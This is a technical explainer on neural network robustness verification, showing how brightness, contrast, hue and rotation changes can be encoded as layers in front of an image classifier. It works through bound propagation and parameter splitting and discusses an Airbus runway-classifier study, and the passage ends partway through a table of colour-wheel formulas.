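# Encoding image changes such as brightness, hue and rotation as network layers for robustness verification

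## How a change of one parameter becomes an input to a verifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns one score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Small changes to the image can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and neural network verification tries to rule this out by proof instead of testing. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a set of inputs and, when it succeeds, proves a property of the output for every input in the set.

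The usual input set is a pixel box, in which each pixel may vary independently within its own small range. This suits sensor noise much better than a change of lighting or camera angle, where a single number changes thousands of pixels together. Writing the change as extra layers in front of the network lets a verifier take account of this. The enlarged network takes as input the number or few numbers that control the change, called the perturbation parameters, instead of an image. The extra layers make up the perturbation layer. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) proposed such layers for brightness, contrast, hue, saturation, lightness and rotation, and named the method Semantify-NN and the layers SP-layers.

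### Robustness as a positive margin

Let x be an image, c its correct class and f_j(x) the score of class j. The margin of the correct class over class j is the difference f_c(x) − f_j(x). The answer is right when this difference is positive for every j other than c, so only the smallest difference matters. The classifier is locally robust at x, over a set S of changed images, if

min over all x′ in S and all j ≠ c of [ f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) ] > 0.

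Finding the exact smallest change that flips the answer is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. This means that nobody has a fast general algorithm for it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons.

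Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum instead of the exact value. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the set may contain a misclassified image or the bound may be too loose, and the verifier returns "unknown" in both cases. Most questions about perturbation layers concern how loose this bound is and how much computation it takes to tighten it.

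### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer. A typical network alternates affine layers, z = Wx + d, which multiply by weights and add constants, with ReLU layers, which replace each z with max(z, 0).

Interval bounds describe each neuron's range with two numbers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. An affine layer turns the centre into Wμ + d and the radius into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer acts directly on the two endpoints. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

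Using |W| makes the bounds loose because it lets every input take its worst value for each output separately, even when two inputs always move together. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls this the dependency problem, in which the method treats each appearance of a variable in a computation as a separate variable. Gowal and colleagues reduce the problem at the last layer, where two class scores depend on the same neurons from the layer before. They fold the subtraction f_c − f_j into the last layer's weights and bound the difference directly, which is tighter than bounding the two scores and subtracting. This takes little computation, but the problem remains in the earlier layers.

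Linear bounds attack it throughout. They enclose each neuron between two linear functions of the network's input,

A·x + B ≤ z ≤ A′·x + B′,

so that two neurons which rise with the same input still do so in the bounds. Affine layers preserve such bounds exactly. Only the ReLU loses something, and only in one of three cases. Suppose z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output is z itself. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. In these cases the neuron is stable and a single line describes it perfectly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, its graph has a kink at zero, and two straight lines have to enclose the kink:

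αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, with a slope α that can be chosen freely. In their method CROWN, Zhang and colleagues set α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the graph. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Changing only the lower line's slope let Zhang and colleagues certify 19 to 26 percent more pixel change on the two larger ReLU networks in their main comparison. CROWN's successor, α-CROWN, tunes every α by gradient descent. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports that tighter lines on single neurons sometimes give looser bounds on the output, so there is no simple rule for choosing the best α.

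The verifier combines these pieces by working backward from the output. It starts with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron there with one of its lines: the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, the upper line if it is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until only the network's input remains. This procedure, called back-substitution, is still common; *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes it as a light-weight standard method. Finally, the verifier takes the minimum of the linear function over the input set. This is easy for a box, since each input can be set to the end of its range that makes the function smallest.

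To draw the lines for a ReLU, the verifier first needs l and u for that neuron. It can get them by running the same procedure on every earlier layer, or by using interval bounds, which take less computation. With either method, a wide range early in the network makes the lines looser in later layers.

### The image change as a first layer

Now fix one image x and write g_x(p) for the changed image that parameter value p produces. For a plain brightness shift b, g_x(b) adds b to every pixel of x. For a rotation, g_x(θ) is x turned by the angle θ. The composite network is the perturbation layer followed by the classifier, f(g_x(p)), and the robustness problem becomes

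min over all p in [p_min, p_max] and all j ≠ c of [ f_c(g_x(p)) − f_j(g_x(p)) ] > 0.

This has the same form as before, but the set is now an interval of parameter values, which has one dimension. The pixel box for an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 dimensions, because each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each.

The image has not vanished. It has moved from the input into the constants of the new layer, which means that every image needs a composite network of its own. A deployed system shows how little this can involve. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, verified an airborne wildfire detector that Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, developed. They wanted to know whether the detector's confidence could drop as a fire grows brighter. Their layer takes one number s, the intensity of the fire, and returns

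background + s × fire pattern,

where the fire pattern supplies the layer's weights and the background image its constants. Behind this layer stands the unaltered detector. The property to prove is that for every s from 1 up to some maximum the confidence is at least the value at s = 1. Each pair of background and fire pattern gave one such query, and the verifiers solved every one in under five minutes.

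The verifier does not need rewriting either, as long as it can put linear bounds on every operation in the new layer. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended CROWN to any computational graph of standard operations, much as automatic differentiation finds gradients for any such graph. In their software, auto_LiRPA, any input node can vary, and a perturbation layer adds a few nodes to the graph. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that the functions in the layer can even be discontinuous, provided they have linear bounds.

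### Two pixels and one shift

A two-pixel example shows where the gain comes from. The pixels are x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a brightness shift b between −0.15 and 0.15 is added to both. The network outputs x₂ − x₁, which stands in for the margin. Since both pixels change by the same amount, the true output is 0.2 for every b.

The pixel box allows x₁ to lie anywhere in [0.25, 0.55] and x₂ anywhere in [0.45, 0.75]. The smallest difference x₂ − x₁ is therefore 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, and the largest is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Because the lower bound is negative, the verifier cannot prove that the difference stays positive. That bound comes from an image in which the first pixel has brightened by 0.15 and the second has darkened by 0.15, which no brightness shift can produce.

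With the perturbation layer in front, linear bounds represent x₁ exactly as 0.4 + b and x₂ exactly as 0.6 + b. Their difference is (0.6 + b) − (0.4 + b) = 0.2, so the output is exactly 0.2 for every b in the range.

Interval bounds through the same layer do not cancel the shared variable. Given the interval [−0.15, 0.15], the layer outputs [0.25, 0.55] for the first pixel and [0.45, 0.75] for the second. This is the pixel box again, so the output range is still −0.1 to 0.5. Adding the layer therefore does not tighten the range if the verifier uses only interval bounds. Linear bounds without the layer do not tighten it either, because x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs over the pixel box and have no shared variable to cancel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) likewise observes that linear propagation reduces to plain interval arithmetic for sums of independent inputs.

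| Input of the verifier | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel box | −0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| Shift b, through the layer | −0.1 to 0.5 | exactly 0.2 |

The same arithmetic works for any number of pixels. Suppose back-substitution has bounded the margin from below by a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + d, and the brightness may shift by up to r in either direction. Over the pixel box, the worst case lies below the value at the original image by

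r × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

Through the layer, it lies below by only

r × |a₁ + … + aₙ|.

In the example, the coefficients are −1 and 1, so the sums are 2 and 0. If all coefficients had the same sign, the sums would be equal and the layer would not help. The layer helps to the extent that the network compares pixels with one another, and with 3,072 coefficients of mixed sign, the difference between the sums can be very large. In a real network, the advantage also grows through the layers, because narrower ranges in early layers leave fewer unstable neurons in later ones.

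Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, compared box and layer encodings of the input to a network that rebuilds an image from radio symbols. If the receiver misjudges the radio channel, every symbol arrives turned by the same unknown phase angle. A box gives each symbol coordinate its own range, but the true set, apart from some independent noise, is a one-dimensional curve. The prepended layer takes the shared rotation as two numbers and multiplies every symbol by it, while the noise keeps its separate intervals. The verifier computes an upper bound on the average pixel error of the rebuilt image, so smaller values are better. With no phase error, both encodings give a bound of about 0.32 for the smallest network and moderate noise. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, the bound rises to about 0.52 with the box and 0.33 with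 the layer. The layer helped more in networks with more symbols. Over all noise levels and angles, it reduced the median bound from 0.28 to 0.19 with 32 symbols and from 0.46 to 0.27 with 256.

### Cutting the parameter range into pieces

Interval bounds alone can still prove the two-pixel output positive if the range of b is split at zero. On [−0.15, 0], the first pixel lies in [0.25, 0.4] and the second in [0.45, 0.6], so their difference is at least 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05. On [0, 0.15], the ranges are [0.4, 0.55] and [0.6, 0.75], and the difference is again at least 0.05.

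This method, called parameter splitting, works because the minimum over the whole range is the smallest of the minima over the pieces. The brightness shifts trace a line through the space of images. A single box around that line contains many images that no shift can produce, while a chain of small boxes along it contains far fewer.

The length of one piece is the split width. In the example, interval bounds on a piece of width w give an output between 0.2 − w and 0.2 + w, so any width below 0.2 will do. The requirement depends on the margin. Had the second pixel been 0.42 instead of 0.6, the true output would be 0.02, and the pieces would have to be narrower than 0.02. That takes 16 of them, where linear bounds still need one. Mohapatra and colleagues note that the running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces, so the split width is a fair measure of what loose bounds cost. (They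 also describe implicit splitting, a cheaper variant that shares work between pieces and that they designed for rotation.)

Splitting is practical only because the input has so few parameters. Halving one parameter's interval produces two pieces, while halving every side of a 3,072-dimensional pixel box would produce 2^3,072. The advantage shrinks as parameters are added, since splitting k parameters into n pieces each gives n^k combinations. Refaeli and colleagues found blur, which they described with four parameters, much harder to verify than fire intensity, which they described with one. The number of parameters is probably not the whole reason, because their blur also needed a more complicated layer.

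The pieces of the parameter's range can differ in width. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, predict the best size for each new piece from the earlier ones. Branch-and-bound verifiers split a piece further only where a proof has failed.

### Looseness in the layer and looseness in the network

In the example, the brightness shift was exactly linear in b, and the classifier after it was a single subtraction. Usually both are more complex, and either the perturbation layer or the classifier can make the bounds looser.

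Clipping makes the layer's bounds slightly loose. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so a pixel of 0.9 that shifts by b becomes min(0.9 + b, 1), which has a kink at b = 0.1. This equals 0.9 + b − ReLU(b − 0.1), and the ReLU is unstable for b in [−0.15, 0.15]. The rule of Zhang and colleagues sets the ReLU's lower linear bound to zero here, so the upper bound on the pixel is 0.9 + b. At b = 0.15 this bound is 1.05, which is above the maximum pixel value.

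Rotation is a hard case because each new pixel blends several old ones, with weights that depend on sines and cosines of the angle θ. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) argues against bounding each of these operations separately, because the errors add up. It favours dedicated transformation bounds, which use two straight lines in θ for each pixel to enclose the pixel's value under the whole rotation. Interval bounds are the special case in which both lines are flat.

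For looseness in the network, keep the darker pixel of the example, x₁ = 0.4 + b, and let the margin be

ReLU(x₁ − 0.4) − ½·ReLU(x₁) + 0.25.

The neuron ReLU(x₁) is stable because x₁ stays between 0.25 and 0.55. The other neuron is unstable because its input is b, which can be negative or positive. Treating b ≥ 0 and b < 0 separately gives a true margin of 0.05 + |b|/2, which is never below 0.05. But Zhang and colleagues' rule sets the slope α to 1 here, which gives the lower bound 0.05 + b/2. At b = −0.15 this bound is −0.025, so the proof fails even though the layer is exact and the true margin is positive. With α = ½ the lower bound is exactly 0.05. α-CROWN searches for slopes that improve the bound in this way.

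Splitting at b = 0 also repairs the proof, and it needs no tuning, because the neuron is then stable on each interval. More generally, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that once every unstable neuron is fixed to one of its linear pieces, the network is an affine map over the whole input set. Splitting the parameter range into narrower intervals fixes more neurons in this way. Splitting is a dependable remedy because it tightens both the layer and the network, but for the same reason it doesn't show which of them caused the problem. A method that needs very fine splits may have a bad encoding, or it may have a good encoding and a network that is difficult to verify.

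Le and colleagues' experiments do pull the two apart. They trained some of their decoders with an extra penalty on how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input, and left others as they were. They then put 350 queries, each asking for proof that the error stays below some threshold, to their largest decoder at phase errors of up to 10 degrees:

| Training of the decoder | Proved with the box | Proved with the layer |
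|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| With the penalty | 19 | 192 |

The layer made no difference with ordinary training, because the bounds grew too wide inside the network, but with the penalty, the outcome of about half of the queries depended on the encoding. Interval bounds proved none of the queries in any of the four combinations, as expected from the two-pixel example.

### Why a grid of tested values is not a proof

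Even with only one parameter, testing many values cannot replace verification. Mohapatra and colleagues explain why. Suppose someone tests a million evenly spaced rotation angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and the classifier is right at 30 degrees and at the next angle, 30.00009 degrees. It may still be wrong at one of the infinitely many angles between them. Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce a margin that is positive at every grid point and negative in a narrow interval between two neighbours.

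Testing a grid of angles proves robustness only when combined with a guarantee on how fast the margin can change. If the margin changes by at most L per degree and the grid points are h degrees apart, every angle is within h/2 degrees of a tested one, so a margin above Lh/2 at every grid point proves that the margin stays positive across the range. But L has to be a proven bound for the entire range, and finding one small enough to be useful is the same kind of work that a verifier does.

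Cleverer searches can also miss misclassified images. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small network and an image of an eight. A standard attack, which follows the gradient towards a wrong answer, ran for 200 steps from ten random starting points within a pixel box of radius 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a two.

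A search can give an upper limit on the range that can be certified. The smallest parameter value at which it finds a wrong answer is an attack bound, and no correct verifier can certify a range that includes it. The certified bound is the largest value up to which a verifier has proved the answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues find theirs by bisection, repeatedly running the verifier on a trial range and enlarging the range if the margin is positive or shrinking it if not. The true breaking point lies between the certified bound and the attack bound. For hue, on a colour wheel of length 6, Mohapatra and colleagues report an average certified bound of 0.974 and an average attack bound of 1.456 on one CIFAR-10 network. A finer search grid could only have lowered the attack bound, and better verifier bounds or finer splits could only have raised the certified bound. The gap alone does not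 show which of the two is further from the true breaking point.

Some experiments fix the parameter range in advance and instead report a certified rate, the share of test images that the verifier proves are correctly classified over the whole range. Cohen and colleagues list it next to clean accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly when the images are unchanged. The range includes the unchanged image, so the certified rate cannot exceed clean accuracy. A certified rate of 65 percent is close to the best possible for a network with 66 percent clean accuracy, but weak for a network with 98 percent clean accuracy.

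## Brightness and contrast on an aircraft runway classifier

Brightness and contrast are the easiest image changes to write as layers, because they only add to or multiply the pixel values until a pixel reaches black or white. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tested both changes on an Airbus prototype network that recognises objects on the runway in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, a joint study by Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Such a network could reduce pilots' workload while they taxi. Airbus had collected video from 400 flights over two years for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing.

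The prototype sorts greyscale images into four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative", which means that there is no object. Airbus cut squares of 224 by 224 pixels out of the videos and shrank them to 32 by 32, so the network has 1,024 inputs. It has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3 percent. (Airbus will not use this network in its products as it stands.)

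The team verified it with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Marabou is exact, meaning that given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a counterexample, here a changed image that the network gets wrong. Loose bounds therefore make Marabou slower, whereas they would prevent a single pass of CROWN from proving the property.

### One added neuron for brightness

Write x′ᵢ for pixel i of the original image and xᵢ for the value that the classifier receives. A brightness shift b gives

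xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b.

Elboher and colleagues put a new input layer of 1,025 neurons in front of the classifier, with one neuron for each pixel and one for the brightness change b. Each of the classifier's original inputs xᵢ is the sum of its pixel's neuron and b, with both weights set to 1 and all biases set to 0. For a brightness query, the verifier fixes each pixel neuron at that pixel's value in the image and lets b vary between −β and β.

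Here the image's pixel values are fixed inputs, and the layer's constants do not depend on them, so a single composite network works for all 1,145 images. If each of these inputs is instead allowed to vary by up to ε around its pixel value, the same network represents brightness changes and pixel noise together.

### Why contrast needs a network for each image

A contrast change stretches or shrinks the distance of every pixel from a mean value μ:

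xᵢ = μ + c(x′ᵢ − μ).

Elboher and colleagues use a contrast layer with a single input, c, which connects to pixel i with weight x′ᵢ − μ and bias μ, where x′ᵢ is the pixel's original value. The image is unchanged at c = 1 and uniformly grey at c = 0. They set μ to 0.2585, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c vary between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. A pixel of 0.6585 gets the weight 0.4, so c = 1.2 brightens it to 0.2585 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.7385.

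The contrast layer stores the image in its weights, so each image needs its own composite network. Keeping the pixel copies as inputs, as for brightness, would require the layer to compute c × x′ᵢ, a product of two inputs. Elboher and colleagues note that verification algorithms typically support only linear operations, apart from activation functions such as ReLU. They also saw no immediate way to combine contrast with noise. If noise nᵢ disturbs a pixel before the contrast change, the result contains c × nᵢ, which is again a product of two variables.

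This obstacle depends on the order of the two changes, though. Noise that arises after the contrast change gives

xᵢ = μ + c(x′ᵢ − μ) + nᵢ,

which is linear in c and nᵢ for a fixed image. The same form can stand in for the other order. Noise of up to ε before the contrast change becomes noise of at most (1 + γ)ε after it, so a proof for the larger radius covers both cases. At γ = 0.1 that widens the noise range by only 10 percent. Each image would still need its own network.

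Some newer verifiers also accept products directly, including α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) defines the verifier's task as proving F(x) > 0 over a box, where F may combine any supported nonlinear functions. α,β-CROWN also came first in the 2026 verification contest, which included a power-grid benchmark with quadratic functions, sines and cosines (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

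The price of a product is some looseness, and for contrast it looks modest. If c is at least c₀ and the pixel x is at least x₀, then

c·x ≥ c₀·x + x₀·c − c₀·x₀,

and the right-hand side is linear. It falls short of the true product by (c − c₀)(x − x₀). With c between 0.9 and 1.1 and noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, the shortfall is at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per pixel, and cutting the range of c in half halves it. How much this would hurt deeper in a network is hard to guess. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe applies a uniform change of brightness or contrast, so the contest offers no measurement.

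### Both changes in one clipped layer

Mohapatra and colleagues combine brightness and contrast in one layer of Semantify-NN, and they add the limits of the pixel scale:

x → min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1).

In this formula, c is the change in contrast, so c = 0 leaves the contrast unchanged, and scaling is about black instead of the mean. Because x is a constant, the expression is affine in c and b together. For example, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.8 + 0.8c + b before clipping. The Airbus form of contrast is a special case, because scaling about the mean equals scaling about black and then shifting by b = −cμ. Elboher and colleagues left simultaneous brightness and contrast changes to future work, but for a fixed image, encoding both takes only one more input neuron.

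Clipping is the only part that is not affine. With z for the value before clipping, it equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which means two ReLUs per pixel. For the pixel of 0.8:

| c | b | z | ReLU(z) | ReLU(z − 1) | New pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

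If c varies between −0.1 and 0.1 and b between −0.2 and 0.2, then z lies between 0.52 and 1.08, so ReLU(z) is stable and ReLU(z − 1) is unstable. The upper line for ReLU(z − 1) is (z − 0.52)/7, so the lower bound on the pixel is z − (z − 0.52)/7. The lower bound's error is largest at z = 1, where the bound is 0.93 and the true pixel is 1.

With these ranges, only bright and dark pixels cause error. A pixel between about 0.22 and 0.73 can't reach either limit, so both of its ReLUs are stable and the layer treats it exactly. On images the size of the Airbus ones, clipping would add 2,048 ReLUs to the classifier's 8,000, and many of the added ones would be stable.

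Mohapatra and colleagues tested this layer by fixing the largest contrast change at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 and measuring the average certified bound for brightness, which reduces a two-parameter region to one number per contrast level. A larger contrast range contains the smaller ones, so the true safe range for brightness cannot grow as the contrast range widens. For each of 200 test images, they picked one wrong class at random and ruled out only that class. The Airbus queries are stricter because they require ruling out all three wrong classes.

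### What a saturating camera does to a proof

The Airbus encodings omit the clipping that real cameras apply to pixel values above 1.0. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 0.9 and 0.6 and the scene brightens by 0.3. The brightness layer outputs 1.2 and 0.9, which still differ by 0.3, but a camera records 1.0 and 0.9, which differ by 0.1. No value of b produces the camera's pair, because adding b to both pixels preserves their difference. The recorded image therefore lies outside the set that the verifier checked, and the network may misclassify it even though the proof is valid. Conversely, a counterexample may contain a pixel of 1.2, which no camera can record.

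The lack of clipping hardly matters for small shifts, but the Airbus study went up to β = 0.5. Each pixel leaves the 0-to-1 scale at some shift in that range, unless its value is exactly 0.5. The images are also fairly dark. If the average pixel is about 0.26, a shift of −0.3 already takes it below zero. A camera would record much of such a scene as solid black, while the layer passes on negative values that preserve all the detail. The proofs for large brightness ranges may well overstate the network's robustness as a result. Contrast has a milder form of the same problem. At c = 1.9, pixels above 0.65 or below 0.12 leave the scale.

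A proof for brightness and noise together covers some saturation, because clipping moves a pixel only by its overshoot. If no pixel of the original image is above 0.95 or below 0.05, a proof for shifts of up to 0.1 and noise of up to 0.05 also holds for the clipped images. But proofs with that much noise were rare. Adding the two ReLUs per pixel to the brightness layer would handle clipping more directly. The single composite network would still work for all images, since x′ᵢ + b is still a sum.

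### Filling a grid with few queries

Elboher and colleagues combined five noise levels (0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2) with six brightness levels (0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1), giving 30 combinations per image. Many of the answers follow from others, because every brightness shift of up to 0.1 is also a shift of up to 0.2. A proof at 0.2 therefore also holds at 0.1, and a counterexample at 0.1 is also one at 0.2. The same is true for noise.

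Their algorithm uses this monotonicity to find the border between proved and refuted combinations. It starts with the smallest brightness level and the largest noise level. If Marabou finds a counterexample, that noise level also fails at every larger brightness level, and the algorithm lowers the noise by one step. If Marabou finds a proof, the proof also covers every smaller noise level at that brightness, and the algorithm raises the brightness by one step. Each run settles the rest of a row or column, so a five-by-six grid takes at most 10 runs if none times out. With m levels of each kind, the number of runs grows in proportion to m, while testing every combination would take m² runs. For contrast, which has only one parameter, they ran a binary search over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

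The algorithm ran Marabou 13,231 times for brightness and noise and deduced 59 percent of the results. That is about 12 runs per image, more than the 10 the walk should need, probably because of timeouts. After each timeout, the algorithm marks the combination as unknown and searches the rest of that column separately. For contrast, it ran Marabou 3,915 times and deduced 62 percent of the results.

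The saving matters because a single query could run for up to 22,500 seconds, a little over six hours, and a single image for up to 80 hours. For brightness and noise, 48 of the 1,145 images exceeded the limit, and the results exclude them. Elboher and colleagues write that every contrast query finished in time, but their detailed counts list five as unknown, all at γ = 0.7 or more.

The method works for any perturbation layer whose larger parameter ranges contain the smaller ones, not only for brightness. It does not make individual queries easier.

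### How robust the classifier turned out to be

The table gives the number of images, out of 1,097, for which Marabou proved that the answer stays correct over the whole range.

| Noise up to | No brightness change | Shift up to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 1,044 | 1,013 | 988 | 958 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 194 | 146 | 100 | 69 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

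For brightness alone, Marabou solved every query. Each query covered the full range from −β to β without the researchers splitting it, and the proofs took 70 to 84 seconds on average. At β = 0.5, Marabou certified 958 of all 1,342 test images, or 71 percent, compared with the classifier's clean accuracy of 85 percent.

Comparing the cells for noise of 0.1 and a shift of 0.1 tests the perturbation layer directly, because noise of up to 0.1 is exactly the pixel box that a verifier without the layer would have to use for a brightness shift of up to 0.1. Marabou proved 14 images robust over this box and 1,073 with the layer. Better bounds could not have closed most of that gap, because Marabou found real counterexamples in the box for 829 images. No brightness shift can produce these counterexamples, except in the few cases where the shift alone also fools the network.

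Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness changes. This is expected at equal ranges, because the noise set contains all the brightness shifts. But even noise of only 0.05 produced counterexamples for 325 images, while brightness shifts of up to 0.5, a range ten times as large, did so for 139. The noise figure may be far too low, since 537 of the queries at that level ended without an answer.

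They also describe the effect of brightness as minor. That is fair for the top row of the table, but brightness and noise together do much more damage than that row suggests. With noise of 0.05, raising the brightness range from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of proofs from 235 to 69. Timeouts don't explain the drop, because the number of images with a counterexample rose from 325 to 533 over the same range.

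For contrast, Marabou proved the classifier robust on 1,103 of the 1,145 images at γ = 0.1, 839 at 0.5 and 241 at 0.9. Elboher and colleagues judge the classifier similarly robust to contrast and brightness, but the two scales are hard to compare. A contrast change of 0.5 changes a white pixel by 0.37 and a pixel near the mean hardly at all, while a brightness shift of 0.5 changes every pixel by 0.5. Robustness over large contrast ranges is also close to impossible. At γ = 1 the range would include c = 0, where all images become the same grey square and the network must classify them identically. At γ = 0.9 images can keep as little as a tenth of their contrast, so the low figure is probably due more to this loss of contrast than to a flaw in the classifier.

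### Earlier encodings and later uses

Neither layer was new in 2024. Mohapatra and colleagues mention that Neurify, a verifier from 2018, already handled brightness and contrast as linear changes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio published an encoding the same year. They and other colleagues later checked whether networks that locate runway corners for aircraft are robust to noise and to changes in brightness and contrast.

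Airbus has also tried the layers on a harder task, with less success. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, wrote brightness and contrast layers for auto_LiRPA and applied them to a network that draws a box around the runway during landing, using colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. They tried to certify that the predicted box keeps an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true one, where the overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. CROWN certified 94 percent of boxes for brightness shifts of up to 0.004 and 67 percent for shifts of up to 0.008, which are one and two grey levels on the usual scale of 255. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation because it uses interval bounds inside the network, certified none in either case. Pixel noise had to be about ten times smaller than a brightness shift for a similar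 result, with 97 percent certified at 0.0004 and 28 percent at 0.0008.

These ranges are far smaller than the taxiing classifier's 0.5, but the comparison isn't fair because the images have almost 200 times as many inputs, and CROWN computes one set of bounds while Marabou keeps searching for hours. Cohen and colleagues attribute the low bounds on images taken from far away to a design flaw in their detector. That may be right, but the verifier can also cause a low lower bound.

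Image size still limits this kind of work in 2026. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which concerns changes of camera view, again uses a runway classifier that takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, so that verifiers can handle it. *IoUCert* (2026) extends verification to larger runway detectors of the SSD and YOLO families, but uses random subsets of 50 images per dataset because one image can take minutes. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) covers large pretrained networks that label every pixel of an image. It darkens selected bright pixels, each by its own amount, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The recent layer most similar to the Airbus brightness layer is the wildfire layer of Refaeli and colleagues, in which one number scales a fixed pattern instead of shifting every pixel equally.

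## Hue, saturation and lightness as ReLU layers

Brightness and contrast changes apply the same formula to a pixel's red, green and blue values. Colour changes affect these values differently. For example, when an orange pixel turns green, its red value falls and its green value rises. Layers for colour changes therefore need more parts, but the parts are simple because the usual colour formulas are piecewise linear.

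In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hosseini and Poovendran attacked a classifier by shifting the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amount, searching for shifts that fooled it. The changed picture still shows the same object with the same outlines, though its pixel values can differ greatly from the original. Mohapatra and colleagues presented Semantify-NN (CVPR 2020) as a way to prove robustness against such changes.

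In this design, the pixel box is the special case with one parameter for every pixel value. Changes with finitely many settings, such as moving the image by whole pixels, need no layer because a computer can classify every changed image in turn. Colour changes have continuous parameters, so they do need a layer, and ReLUs are enough to build it.

### Three numbers for a colour

The HSL colour space describes a colour by its hue, saturation and lightness. Let M be the largest and m the smallest of a pixel's red, green and blue values R, G and B. The lightness is

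l = (M + m)/2,

which is 0 for black and 1 for white. The saturation is

s = (M − m) / (1 − |2l − 1|),

which is 0 for grey and 1 for the most vivid colour possible at that lightness.

The hue h is a position on the colour wheel. Mohapatra and colleagues number the wheel from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60 degrees. Red is at 0, yellow at 1, green at 2, cyan at 3, blue at 4, magenta at 5, and red again at 6. W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4* (2022), the standard for colours on web pages, gives a formula for the hue that depends on which colour value is largest. If red is the largest, h is (G − B)/(M − m), plus 6 if that is negative. If green is the largest, h is 2 + (B − R)/(M − m). If blue is the largest, h is 4 + (R − G)/(M − m).

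An orange pixel with red 0.8, green 0.5 and blue 0.2 has lightness 0.5, saturation 0.6/1 = 0.6 and hue 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, or 30 degrees.

The divisions and case distinctions would be awkward for a verifier, but they take place before it starts. The image is fixed, so h, s and l are constants for each pixel, and the layer only has to convert the changed colour back to red, green and blue. The conversion for red is

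R = l + s × (1 − |2l − 1|) × (φ_R(h) − ½),

where φ_R depends only on the hue and lies between 0 and 1. Green and blue use the same formula with φ_G and φ_B.

Mohapatra and colleagues vary hue, saturation and lightness one at a time. If only the hue changes, everything except φ is constant, and if only the saturation changes, s is multiplied by a constant. Changing two of the three together would multiply two varying quantities, the same obstacle that arose with contrast and noise on the runway classifier.

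### The colour wheel in ReLUs

The wheel has six parts, with a straight line or a constant for each channel in each part:

| Hue h | φ_R | φ_G | φ_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | h | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 − h | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | h − 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 4 − h | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | h − 4 | 0 | 1 |
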